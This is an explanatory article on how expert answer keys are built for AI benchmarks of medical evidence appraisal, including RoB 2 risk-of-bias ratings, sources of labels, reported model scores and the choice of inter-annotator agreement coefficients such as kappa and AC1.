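# How experts label benchmarks that test whether AI can appraise scientific evidence

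## What these benchmarks ask and where their answer keys come from

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a system's score is usually the share of its answers that match the key. Some benchmarks test evidence appraisal, which means judging how far a study's methods and reporting support its conclusions. A typical question gives the system the published report of a medical trial and asks whether the investigators really assigned patients to treatments at random, or whether the patients who dropped out could have distorted the result. Human experts supply the answers by reading the same report, because the answers can't be looked up. Experts often disagree, so the benchmark's developers need a procedure for turning expert judgements into a key.

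Evidence appraisal requires a system to judge whether a study's findings are believable, not just whether the paper supports a given claim, as in claim verification. Suppose a trial report states that a drug cut pain scores by a third. A reader can easily confirm that the report supports the claim "pain scores fell by a third in this trial". An appraiser has to decide whether to believe the figure, given that the patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own pain. The report may not mention this weakness, so the appraiser has to notice it.

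These benchmarks use medical studies. Medicine relies heavily on systematic reviews, in which a team collects every study it can find on a question, appraises each one and combines the results. To make the appraisals comparable, methodologists have published appraisal tools, which are sets of questions with rules for turning the answers into a rating.

### How one appraisal tool works

RoB 2 is a tool for rating risk of bias in randomised trials, which assign treatments at random. Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study's design, conduct or reporting pushed its result in one direction. Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019), in *RoB 2*, presented the tool as the successor to the 2008 Cochrane tool, named after the international organisation known for its systematic reviews of health care. Each rating applies to one result, so a trial can have several. In an example from Cochrane,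 a trial's result for deaths by the end of treatment might rate as low risk, while its result for deaths at two years rates as high.

The tool has five domains, each a route by which bias can get in:

1. the randomisation process
2. deviations from the intended treatments
3. missing outcome data
4. measurement of the outcome
5. selection of the reported result

The five domains contain 22 signalling questions, which are narrow questions that inform the broader judgement. Assessors answer "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", or mark a question "not applicable" if an earlier answer has made it unnecessary. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, the chapter on RoB 2 in Cochrane's handbook, explain that "yes" normally implies firm evidence and "probably yes" implies a judgement. Both have the same effect on the rating.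 A missing detail does not always call for "no information". If an experienced trials unit ran a large trial for a regulator and the report omits how the unit concealed the allocation sequence, an assessor may reasonably answer "probably yes" to the question about concealment, though another careful assessor can easily disagree.

*Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2019), the full guidance to the tool, has a table for each domain that maps every combination of answers to a proposed rating. The table for missing outcome data has five rows, where "yes" includes "probably yes" and "no" includes "probably no".

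| Data for nearly all participants? | Evidence that the gaps did not bias the result? | Could missingness depend on the true outcome? | Is it likely that it did? | Proposed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | – | Low risk |
| No, or no information | Yes | – | – | Low risk |
| No, or no information | No | No | – | Low risk |
| No, or no information | No | Yes, or no information | No | Some concerns |
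| No, or no information | No | Yes, or no information | Yes, or no information | High risk |

One example in the guidance is a trial of a programme to help people stop smoking. Some people in the comparison group leave because they are getting nothing new, and go on smoking. Some in the treatment group leave because they have already quit. Suppose a fifth of the outcomes are missing and the investigators did not check whether this affected the result. The answers to the four questions are no, no, yes and yes, and the domain is rated high risk. A second assessor who gives the same first three answers but finds nothing suspicious in the dropouts answers "probably no" to the last question, and the rating becomes "some concerns".

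Even the first question is open to interpretation. "Nearly all" means that the missing outcomes, whatever they were, could not have made an important difference to the result. Under the guidance, data from 95% of participants are often enough for continuous outcomes such as blood pressure. The guidance gives no fixed figure for yes-or-no outcomes such as death, because the proportion needed depends on how common the event is.

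The overall RoB 2 rating depends on the ratings of the five domains. It is low if every domain is low, "some concerns" if at least one domain raises some concerns and none is high, and high if any domain is high. It can also be high if several domains raise some concerns that together substantially lower confidence in the result. The assessor decides how many domains that takes, and may override any proposed rating if they write down why. Benchmark builders would like a fully mechanical version of RoB 2, but it would leave out the judgment that the tool's developers included on purpose.

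Other tools and guidelines cover neighbouring ground:

- **AMSTAR** is a checklist for appraising the methods of systematic reviews.
- **PRISMA** is a guideline on what the report of a systematic review should contain.
- **CONSORT** is the equivalent guideline for reports of randomised trials. A badly run trial can satisfy it by describing its faults in full.
- **ROBINS-I** is a risk-of-bias tool for studies that compare treatments without randomising anyone.
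- **GRADE** is a system for rating the certainty of a whole body of evidence. Risk of bias in the individual studies is one of its inputs.

### Labels from published reviews

The easiest way to get an answer key is to reuse one that experts have already produced. Review teams publish their risk-of-bias ratings, and a benchmark builder can pair each trial report with its rating and use the rating as the gold label, the answer the benchmark treats as correct. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) built RoBBR this way in *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports*. Its four tasks draw on more than 500 biomedical papers.

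*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiMed-RoB, a larger and later benchmark with 860 trials and 14,820 queries, assembled without commissioning any new risk-of-bias labels. Of these queries, 13,772 come from 626 RoB 2 assessments of results from 201 trials, with 22 signalling questions per assessment. Cochrane reviews supplied 467 of the assessments, and the other 159 came from files that researchers had deposited on the data-sharing site Figshare. The remaining 1,048 queries use the older Cochrane tool and come from two earlier benchmarks, with 335 from RoBBR. If a review team made a mistake in one of those 335, AI systems can be marked wrong for a correct answer in both RoBBR and LogiMed-RoB.

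A benchmark builder who borrows labels from existing reviews can't control who made them, what instructions the reviewers had, how they settled disagreements or what they read. The handbook chapter tells reviewers to record all their sources, which may include trial registries and information from the trial's investigators. An AI system that sees only the published article can therefore lose points for lacking information the reviewers had. In RoBBR, the names and definitions of the biases also vary between reviews, so items about similarly named biases may be different questions. Different reviews sometimes rate the same trial differently, as discussed in a later section.

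Huang and colleagues treat their labels as expert consensus, arguing that several experts validated the source assessments during peer review. That seems too generous, because peer reviewers may well read a table of ratings without appraising every trial again. Medical annotators did recheck 210 of the items under the older tool, about a fifth, and reached 93.5% agreement. But that figure is for the accuracy of the text excerpts shown to the model and doesn't measure whether the risk ratings were right.

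### Questions from examinations

Medical school examinations also test appraisal, and benchmarks can reuse their questions. Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, compiled CareMedEval from French examinations for sixth-year medical students. It has 534 multiple-choice questions on 37 scientific articles. One question asks for the main limitation of a trial of convalescent plasma for severe Covid-19 pneumonia. The options include the 2:1 randomisation, the choice of primary endpoint, the number of participants and the trial's location in Argentina.

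Examiners chose the questions in this benchmark, which cover more than appraisal. Only 132 of the 534 questions, about a quarter, are labelled as testing biases and limitations. Many of the others are about statistics or recognising the study design. The models did worst on the limitations questions, so a score over the whole set overstates how well they appraise evidence.

The answers to the official national examination papers were not public, so Bonzi and colleagues worked out their own with the help of a general practitioner. That part of the answer key is therefore new annotation by a very small group. The mock examinations in the set came with corrections by medical professionals, and 204 questions have written justifications.

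The effect of an error in the key depends on the scoring rule. Each question has five options, of which 2.6 are correct on average, so the key contains five yes-or-no decisions per question, or 2,670 in all. Under exact matching, a flawless answer scores zero if the key has one of these decisions wrong. Under the examination's own scheme, an answer with one mismatch gets half a point and an answer with two gets a quarter. However, an answer that misses an essential option or includes an unacceptable one gets nothing. When given the full article and not asked to reason first, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.49 by exact match and 0.68 by the examination's scheme, just under the pass mark of 0.70. With reasoning, the best model in the study, GPT-OSS-120b, scored 0.54 and 0.71. These results are from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

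### New labels from experts

The third source is new annotation, in which the builder recruits people to appraise studies for the benchmark. *ROBoto2* (Hevia, Chintalapati and colleagues, 2025) provides RoB 2 labels for 521 reports of trials in children, with answers to 8,954 signalling questions. Annotators made some labels by hand and others with the help of a language model. With new annotation, the builder can choose the result to rate, write the instructions, decide what the annotators may read and keep every label they gave before discussion. The builder still cannot control how much the annotators agree, because experts bring habits from earlier reviews and instructions cannot supply facts that a vague trial report leaves out. Experts' time is also expensive, which limits the size of the dataset.

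Scoring a system against new labels instead of old ones can change its apparent ability considerably. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings by OpenAI's ChatGPT-o3 with those of the study's own panel and those in the original reviews. Median kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.33 against the panel and 0.14 against the original reviews. Both are low, but the first is more than twice the second. The comparison doesn't show which human ratings were more accurate. A panel can agree with a model more often because the panel appraised the studies more carefully, or because it worked from the same limited material as the model.

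### What current models score on LogiMed-RoB

Huang and colleagues give most prominence to the 45.13% scored by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best result among ten models. This score measures whether a model's answers are consistent with one another: whether it skipped the questions that its earlier answers ruled out, whether its five domain ratings match those the rules produce from its own answers, and whether its overall rating follows from the domain ratings. A model could get a perfect score and still disagree with the experts on every trial.

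The paper also reports how closely eight of the models agreed with the expert domain ratings, measured in two ways. In the first, the model gave the rating directly. In the second, the model answered the signalling questions and a program applied the rules to its answers.

| Model | Answers fully consistent (%) | Direct rating matches experts (%) | Rule-derived rating matches experts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
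| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.1 | 67.9 | 70.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.4 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.9 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT 5.1 | 23.8 | 55.4 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.9 | 51.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4 | 34.9 | 58.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 46.4 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 36.8 | 57.7 |

Llama 4 Maverick is almost never consistent from end to end, but when the rules are applied for it, it matches the experts about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. The newest models tested date from early 2026 and stronger ones have come out since, so the table is better evidence about the measures than about what AI can do now.

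Another problem with the consistency figure is that the benchmark's rules do not always match the official ones. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that participants and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that no deviations arose because of the trial context, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the domain as low risk. Huang and colleagues mark this wrong and give "some concerns" as the correct rating, but the table in the official guidance gives low risk for these answers. In another example, the model found some concerns in four of the five domains and rated the result as high risk overall. Huang and colleagues also count this as a violation, although the guidance expressly allows it.

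The second discrepancy hardly affects the scores, since Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the benchmark's rule for overall ratings in only two cases. The first, which concerns deviations from the intended treatments, could matter a lot. In that domain, the model's direct ratings matched the benchmark's rules 58% of the time, compared with at least 88% in every other domain. A single mismatch fails the whole assessment, so this domain alone limits the headline figure to about 58%. However, the rule-derived ratings in this domain matched the experts' ratings more often than the model's direct ratings did (68% against 56%), which would be odd if the rules were badly wrong throughout. The error may be in the write-up rather than the scoring program.

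### Why the key matters beyond the score

Benchmarks also influence what developers work on, as Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay about using AI to help society form accurate beliefs. Finnveden thinks a good benchmark can inspire people to try to beat it for a long time. Finnveden also thinks it shows AI companies and governments when models are becoming seriously good, so that they invest and prepare earlier, but is less sure of this because people may rely on their general impression of how clever a model is. The argument only partly fits evidence appraisal, since its main examples are about forecasting and Finnveden considers automated reviews of randomised medical trials not ambitious enough. Still, if developers train towards benchmarks, they will also train towards the mistakes in the answer key. A model tuned to the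 first LogiMed-RoB example above would learn to depart from the official guidance.

### The procedure in order

For a builder who commissions new labels, the full procedure runs as follows. Not every benchmark includes every step.

1. The builder writes an annotation guide, the rules for choosing a label on each question, and trains the annotators. In a calibration round they label a practice set and discuss it.
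2. Each annotator labels the real items alone. These are the first-pass labels.
3. The builder calculates inter-annotator agreement, which is how often the first-pass labels match, either raw or corrected for chance.
4. Annotators who disagreed discuss the item and try to settle on one answer. This is reconciliation, and its product is the consensus label.
5. A further person decides the items that remain open, which is adjudication.
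6. A separate team labels and reconciles some of the same items. The match between the two teams' consensus labels is the inter-consensus agreement.
7. The builder fixes the gold labels and records what stayed unresolved. A gold label can be a single answer or a soft label, which stores a distribution over several answers.

Wang and colleagues tried this on a small scale for RoBBR, although its main answer key came from published reviews. Annotators labelled items individually, then reconciled their answers within two teams, and the researchers compared the two teams' answers.

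## How agreement between annotators is measured

There are at least half a dozen ways to calculate inter-annotator agreement, and they can give very different results. In one study described below, the same labels score 0.28 on one common measure and 0.82 on another.

### Raw agreement and the correction for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Some matches would happen by chance even if neither annotator read the items. Suppose each independently answers "yes" to a random 90% of items. On average, they will both say "yes" on 81% of items and both say "no" on 1%, so they will agree on 82%. If each said "yes" to a random half of the items, they would agree on only 50%.

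Most agreement coefficients correct for this with one formula:

coefficient = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the raw agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if A equals C, and negative if A is less than C. The coefficients differ in how they estimate C. In the table, k is the number of answer categories, a and b are the shares of the first and second annotators' labels that fall in a given category, and m is the average of a and b. The sums run over all categories.

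| Coefficient | Chance agreement, C | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | sum of a × b | Two annotators, unordered answers |
| Weighted kappa | as for kappa, with partial credit for near misses | Two annotators, ordered answers |
| PABAK | 1/k | Two annotators, unordered answers |
| Gwet's AC1 | sum of m × (1 − m), divided by k − 1 | Two or more annotators, unordered answers |
| Krippendorff's alpha | close to the sum of m², for unordered answers | Two or more annotators, any type of answer, missing labels |

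For Cohen's kappa, C is how often the annotators would match if each kept their own proportions of "yes" and "no" but handed the labels out at random. PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, ignores those proportions and makes every category equally likely. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing a coefficient, gives the same formula under an older name, Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S. With C = 1/k the formula simplifies to

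PABAK = (k × A − 1) / (k − 1)

which is 2A − 1 for a yes-or-no question.

*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, by the statistician Kilem Gwet (2008), models chance agreement differently. Gwet assumes that annotators know the answer to some items and guess on the rest, so only guesses can produce chance agreement. On a yes-or-no question, guesses match half the time. Gwet estimates the share of items that involve guessing as 4m(1 − m), which is highest when the answers are evenly split. Half of this share is 2m(1 − m), the value of C used in AC1. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this value cannot exceed 0.5.

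Weighted kappa is for ordered answers, such as RoB 2's "low", "some concerns" and "high". An exact match gets full credit, a gap of two steps gets none, and a gap of one step gets half under linear weights or three quarters under quadratic weights. A is then the annotators' average credit, and C is the average credit expected by chance. Suppose two annotators use the three ratings equally often, match on 60% of trials, differ by one step on 36% and differ by two steps on 4%. Kappa is 0.40 without weights, 0.51 with linear weights and 0.61 with quadratic weights, so a weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the weights are reported too.

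Answers to signalling questions can't be fully ordered, because "no information" doesn't fall between "yes" and "no". In *Variation observed in consensus judgments between pairs of reviewers*, Kanukula, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied ROB-ME, a tool for rating the risk that studies or results are missing from a meta-analysis. They used weighted agreement for the overall rating but not for the signalling questions. They also counted "yes" and "probably yes" as the same answer, as RoB 2's rating rules do.

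Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For unordered answers, the expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the whole pool differ. For ordered or numerical answers, larger gaps count as more disagreement. James equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when there are two annotators and no missing labels, but alpha is closer to the older Scott's pi, which also pools the two annotators' labels. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to more annotators. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) found that Fleiss' kappa and alpha give practically the same values when the data are complete.

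Krippendorff's alpha is the better choice when some annotators skipped some items. Fleiss' kappa needs the same number of labels on every item, so the analyst has to discard incomplete items, while alpha uses every item with at least two labels. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half the labels at random from simulated data, Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% and alpha barely changed. But real annotators may skip the hardest items, and then no coefficient can recover the disagreement those labels would have shown. "No information" is an answer, so an analyst should not code it as a missing label.

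### Forty-five scientists and two verdicts on their agreement

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own peer reviewers and from three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). The scientists were judging whether someone else's appraisal was right, which is one step removed from appraising the evidence themselves.

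For each criticism, a scientist first decided whether it was correct. If it was, they rated its significance on a three-level scale, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether it came with enough evidence. The scientists were given written guidelines but had no training or calibration round. The work took 469 hours, and the labels became the basis of the PeerReview Bench benchmark. A second scientist independently labelled 27 of the papers, so 908 criticisms were labelled by two scientists.

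| Question | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criticism correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence for it? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

By kappa, the scientists agreed best about significance. By AC1, they agreed worst about it.

The counts in the table are enough to rebuild the correctness result. A pair of scientists could only be compared on significance if both had rated the criticism correct, so they must both have rated 743 of the 908 correct. Raw agreement of 85.8% means 779 matches. That leaves 36 criticisms that both rejected and 129 on which they split, and it makes 88.9% of all the labels "correct". The two coefficients follow:

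- For kappa, C = 0.889² + 0.111² = 0.803, and (0.858 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.28.
- For AC1, C = 2 × 0.889 × 0.111 = 0.197, and (0.858 − 0.197) / (1 − 0.197) = 0.82.

Expected chance agreement is about 0.80 under kappa and 0.20 under AC1, which accounts for the whole gap between the two coefficients. On the same labels, PABAK is 0.72 and Krippendorff's alpha is 0.28.

When one answer dominates, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. Kim and colleagues cite this paradox as their reason for making AC1 the main measure. But kappa is also low because the scientists often disagreed about which criticisms to reject. Of the 165 criticisms that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected only 36, or 22%. The answer key is therefore least reliable on bad criticisms, which is a serious weakness if the benchmark is meant to test whether an AI system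 can spot them. The AC1 of 0.82 doesn't reflect this weakness.

Comparing human and AI criticisms supports the same conclusion. Kappa differs sharply between the two groups, but AC1 hardly differs. For criticisms written by humans, raw agreement was 84.7%, kappa 0.12 and AC1 0.81. For those written by AI models, the figures were 87.6%, 0.47 and 0.84. By the same reconstruction, pairs of scientists both rejected 11 of the human criticisms and split on 87, whereas they both rejected 25 of the AI criticisms and split on 42. The counts are small, but the scientists seem to have agreed much better about which AI criticisms were wrong.

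### The dispute over AC1

Gwet argues against kappa with examples such as two raters who look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, they disagree on the other 7, and they never agree that it is absent. Raw agreement is 94.4%, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which Gwet considers absurd for raters who so rarely differ. Gwet's own statistic, AC1, is 0.94. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, helped make AC1 popular.

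Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, answer with their own example, in which two raters each say "yes" to 90% of items. The raters can disagree on at most 20% of items, so their raw agreement is at least 80%. At 80%, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke also point out that 2m(1 − m) is the probability that two independent raters with the same proportions *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given raw agreement, AC1 rises as the answers become more lopsided, while kappa falls.

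The dispute over kappa and AC1 also extends to research on risk of bias. A letter to the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* criticised a reliability study of a risk-of-bias tool for using kappa instead of AC1. Vach and Gerke call such advice an attempt at "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

Both sides calculate correctly but answer different questions. A benchmark builder can use raw agreement to estimate how often a second expert would have given the same label, and AC1 adds little to it. To find out whether experts can tell flawed trials from sound ones, the builder needs something like kappa. In Gwet's example, the raters never agreed that the trait was absent, so the data contain no evidence that they can recognise its absence. Publishing the full cross-table of the two annotators' labels is safest, because readers can then calculate either coefficient.

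Numerical ratings have the same problem when they bunch together. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored AI-written fact-checks from 0 to 10. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.157, although 73% of the paired scores were within one point of each other. AC2, the weighted version of AC1, averaged 0.764. Alpha was low because scores varied little from item to item, which made even small differences between the annotators count heavily.

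### The same agreement with more answer options

PABAK avoids the argument about skewed answers but depends on the number of answer categories. Dhrangadhariya (2026), in *RoBuster*, reports PABAK for each of the 22 signalling questions in a set of physiotherapy trials labelled with RoB 2. On seven of the questions, two annotators matched on seven of nine trials, or 77.8%. PABAK for these questions is sometimes 0.556, sometimes 0.667 and once 0.704. The formula gives these values for two, three and four answer categories:

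| Answer categories, k | Calculation | PABAK |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2 × 0.778 − 1) / 1 | 0.556 |
| 3 | (3 × 0.778 − 1) / 2 | 0.667 |
| 4 | (4 × 0.778 − 1) / 3 | 0.704 |

This makes some sense, because random answers match less often when there are more options. But the reasoning holds only if annotators seriously consider every option. Adding a fourth option that nobody picks would raise PABAK from 0.667 to 0.704 without changing any labels. Readers therefore can't compare PABAK across questions or benchmarks without knowing the number of options (k) for each question.

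### Agreement on highlighted text

Some benchmarks also ask annotators to highlight the passage that supports each answer. Raw agreement is useless here, because nearly every word in a trial report goes unhighlighted by everyone. The usual measure is pairwise F1, which treats one annotator's highlights as the truth and the other's as predictions:

F1 = 2 × (words both marked) / (2 × words both marked + words only one marked)

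F1 is the same whichever annotator is treated as the reference. Suppose one annotator marks 30 words in a 5,000-word report, the other marks 50, and 20 words overlap. F1 is then (2 × 20)/(30 + 50), or 0.50. Only one annotator marked 40 of the words, so raw agreement is 99.2%, and AC1 is 0.99. Kappa is about 0.50, close to F1, because the two converge as the amount of unmarked text grows.

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical comparison of agreement coefficients, points out that F1 leaves out the words that neither annotator marked. This is an advantage for highlighting, but on a yes-or-no question it would mean ignoring every item that both annotators answered "no". The score also depends on the unit being compared. RoBuster uses F1 on words, but James describes a version that counts only exactly matching passages, which would give the example above a score of zero.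 F1 on highlights measures only whether the annotators marked the same text. Two people can highlight the same sentence and draw opposite conclusions from it, as RoBuster's annotators did in one trial, so agreement on the answers must be measured separately.

### Which labels to count

Agreement has to be measured on first-pass labels, before annotators reconcile their differences. Reconciliation removes every disagreement they manage to settle, so agreement calculated afterwards doesn't measure how reproducible their individual judgements were. Kanukula and colleagues measured a different quantity, inter-consensus agreement, by comparing the consensus labels of separate pairs of reviewers.

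The builder should also calculate agreement separately for each question, because pooling questions can make chance agreement look better than chance. For example, two annotators might never read the trials but know that the answer to one question is usually "yes" and the answer to another is usually "no". They answer the first "yes" 95% of the time and the second "no" 95% of the time, at random. On each question they match 90.5% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. If an analyst pools the two questions, half of all the answers are "yes", so expected chance agreement drops to 50% and kappa rises to 0.81.

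### How wide the margin of error is

Every agreement figure is an estimate from a sample of items and needs a confidence interval. In RoBuster, which double-labelled nine trials, seven matches give an exact 95% interval of 40% to 97% for raw agreement. For a question with two possible answers, the corresponding PABAK interval is −0.20 to 0.94. Even nine matches out of nine are compatible with a true agreement of 66%. Dhrangadhariya acknowledges that double-labelling so few trials limits precision and calls the figures indicative. With 100 trials and the same raw agreement, the interval would extend about eight percentage points either side of the estimate.

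Confidence intervals for coefficients such as kappa and alpha are usually calculated with the bootstrap. The analyst resamples the items with replacement, keeping all the labels on an item together, and recalculates the coefficient. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zapf and colleagues tested this method in 81 simulated scenarios with 50 to 200 items. The intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, and did best with 200 items. The standard formula for Fleiss' kappa did much worse, and Gwet argues in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that researchers should never have used it for confidence intervals. The bootstrap can also mislead when the sample is very small. If annotators agree on all nine trials, they also agree in every resample, so the interval is a single point at 100%.

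The analyst must also resample whole papers rather than individual criticisms, because judgements about the same paper are not independent. Kim and colleagues have 908 doubly labelled criticisms, which would give an interval of about 2.3 points either side of 85.8% if they were independent. But the criticisms come from only 27 papers, and the same two scientists judged all the criticisms of a given paper. Some pairs of scientists will have more similar habits than others. A correlation of just 0.1 between outcomes within a paper would double the margin to nearly 5 points. In a risk-of-bias dataset, the analyst would resample whole trials, since the 22 answers about one trial are not independent either.

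Some researchers report no coefficient when the sample is small. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan*, a health-systems assessment with 36 ratings, left out kappa because an unstable value might mislead. Publishing the raw counts would have served readers better, since they are easy to include and anyone can calculate the uncertainty from them.

### Words for numbers

Researchers often translate coefficients into words. The most common scale is Landis and Koch's, from 1977. McHugh's stricter scale is popular in medicine.

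| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00–0.20 | slight | none |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | moderate |
| above 0.80 | almost perfect | strong, then almost perfect above 0.90 |

McHugh's boundaries differ by 0.01 in places. Landis and Koch admitted that their bands were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guide, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* recounts. *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* summarises McHugh's objection that calling a kappa of 0.61 "substantial" is misleading in a clinical laboratory, where an error rate of about 40% would be serious. That objection overstates the problem, because on a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, a kappa of 0.61 means about 80% agreement, not 61%. Disagreement on a fifth of the items may still be too much for an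 answer key, depending on what the key is for.

A bigger problem is that people apply the words to coefficients they were never meant for. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should use the Landis and Koch scale for AC1, which nearly always comes out higher than kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* agrees. Kim and colleagues do use it for AC1, so the scientists' agreement on correctness is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. RoBuster has separate scales for separate measures, but the results are just as odd. Seven matches out of nine count as "very high" raw agreement, but as "weak" agreement by PABAK if the question has two answers and "moderate" if it has three.

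Kanukula and colleagues applied Landis and Koch's labels more cautiously. They chose the highest band for which there was more than a 95% probability that the true value lay in that band or a higher one. One of their questions had a coefficient of 0.70, which Landis and Koch would call "substantial", but they called it "fair" because the interval ran from 0.26 to 1.00. Their overall rating had a coefficient of 0.47, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.80, and they called it "slight". This method accounts for small samples but not for skewed answers, which are the reason Zapf and colleagues warn against fixed cut-offs. A benchmark's documentation can omit the labels without losing information.

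### Agreement on a wrong answer

No agreement coefficient can show that the agreed answer is right. If two annotators answer a yes-or-no question with accuracies x and y, and their errors are independent, Gwet's formula gives their raw agreement as xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). By this formula, two people who are each right about 92% of the time would agree 85.8% of the time, the figure in the study of 45 scientists. But less accurate people could reach the same figure if they tended to make the same mistakes.

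Annotators can agree because they made the same mistake. For example, two annotators might see "double-blind" in a trial's title and answer that the staff who measured the outcome did not know who got which treatment. Both would be wrong if an appendix that neither of them opened states that the nurse who prepared the drug also recorded the pain scores. James lists other bad reasons for high agreement, including oversimplified guidelines, tight deadlines that lead to superficial judgements, and experts who share the same biases. Low agreement may come from an ambiguous report rather than careless work.

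James recommends checking labels against an outside reference where one exists. A benchmark builder can do this for some signalling questions, for example by asking the investigators how they generated the allocation sequence. But the investigators may not know the answers to others, such as whether missing outcomes depended on their true values.

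## Writing the instructions and training the annotators

RoB 2 is designed for review teams, which need to make defensible judgements about the trials in their own review. Different benchmark annotators need to reach the same answer from the same report, so the annotation guide gives more detailed instructions than an appraisal tool does. Annotators also need training, because two people can read the same instructions differently.

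### One passage, two answers

Two annotators working with Dhrangadhariya on the RoBuster project appraised a trial of occupational therapy at home for people who had had a stroke. They had to say whether outcome data were available for all, or nearly all, participants. Both highlighted the same passage in the trial's flow chart, which gave these numbers:

| Group | Allocated | Assessed at eight weeks | Share assessed |
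|---|---|---|---|
| Routine services | 71 | 69 | 97.2% |
| Intervention service | 67 | 64 | 95.5% |
| Both groups | 138 | 133 | 96.4% |

One annotator answered "yes" and the other "no". The "yes" alone would be enough to rate the missing-data domain as low risk. Neither annotator had misread the report, but RoB 2 leaves assessors to decide whether the missing outcomes could have made an important difference, and the two apparently used different thresholds.

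The team then wrote a threshold into its guide. Annotators answer "yes" if outcome data are available for at least 95% of participants and "no" otherwise, so they answer "yes" for the stroke trial.

This rule is easier to apply than the official definition, but it sometimes gives a different answer, because the official guidance suggests 95% only for continuous outcomes. Suppose the outcome in the stroke trial had been death, and four of the 69 people assessed under routine services had died (5.8%), compared with two of the 64 assessed under the new service (3.1%). The new service would look better. But if the three people missing from the new service group had died and the two missing from the routine services group had survived, the rates would be 7.5% for the new service and 5.6% for routine services, and the new service would look worse. The answer under the 95% rule would still be "yes".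 Seven of RoBuster's 41 trials have death as their primary outcome, and the rule as described makes no exception for them.

Even with a numerical threshold, annotators need to know whether it applies to the whole trial or to each group. If 99 of 100 people in one group have data and 92 of 100 in the other, the trial passes overall at 95.5%, but the second group fails. Annotators also need to know what counts as data. Higgins and colleagues treat imputed values, which investigators calculate to fill gaps, as missing.

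Annotators can also misapply a clear rule. In a trial of activity monitors for trainee doctors, five of the 104 people randomised withdrew, leaving 99 (95.2%), so the answer under the rule is "yes". RoBuster's expert answered "no". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered "yes" from the same sentence and was marked wrong. Dhrangadhariya presents this as a strict expert disagreeing with a lenient model, but the model was right and the answer key is wrong unless outcome data were missing for more people than the passage mentions.

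### What the guide has to settle

RoB 2 rates one result at a time, so the guide must say which result. RoBuster's team put the chosen outcome in the name of each trial's file. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* (D'Souza, Macdowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate procedure, which its authors used in their review of remote therapies for alcohol and drug use. They took the outcomes that the trials measured most often, preferred laboratory tests to patients' own reports, and chose the time point nearest the end of treatment. This gave them 49 results to assess from 34 trials. The paper also cites a 2024 study of 267 non-Cochrane reviews, 81.7% of which wrongly rated whole studies instead of individual results.

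Annotators also need to know which effect they are appraising. A trial can estimate the effect of being assigned a treatment or the effect of following it, and RoB 2 has different questions about deviations from treatment for each. RoBuster uses the effect of assignment throughout.

If annotators highlight text as evidence, the guide has to specify how much to highlight. In the pilot before RoBuster, some annotators marked whole paragraphs and others marked only the most informative words. RoBuster's guide calls for a phrase, a sentence or several sentences, depending on the question.

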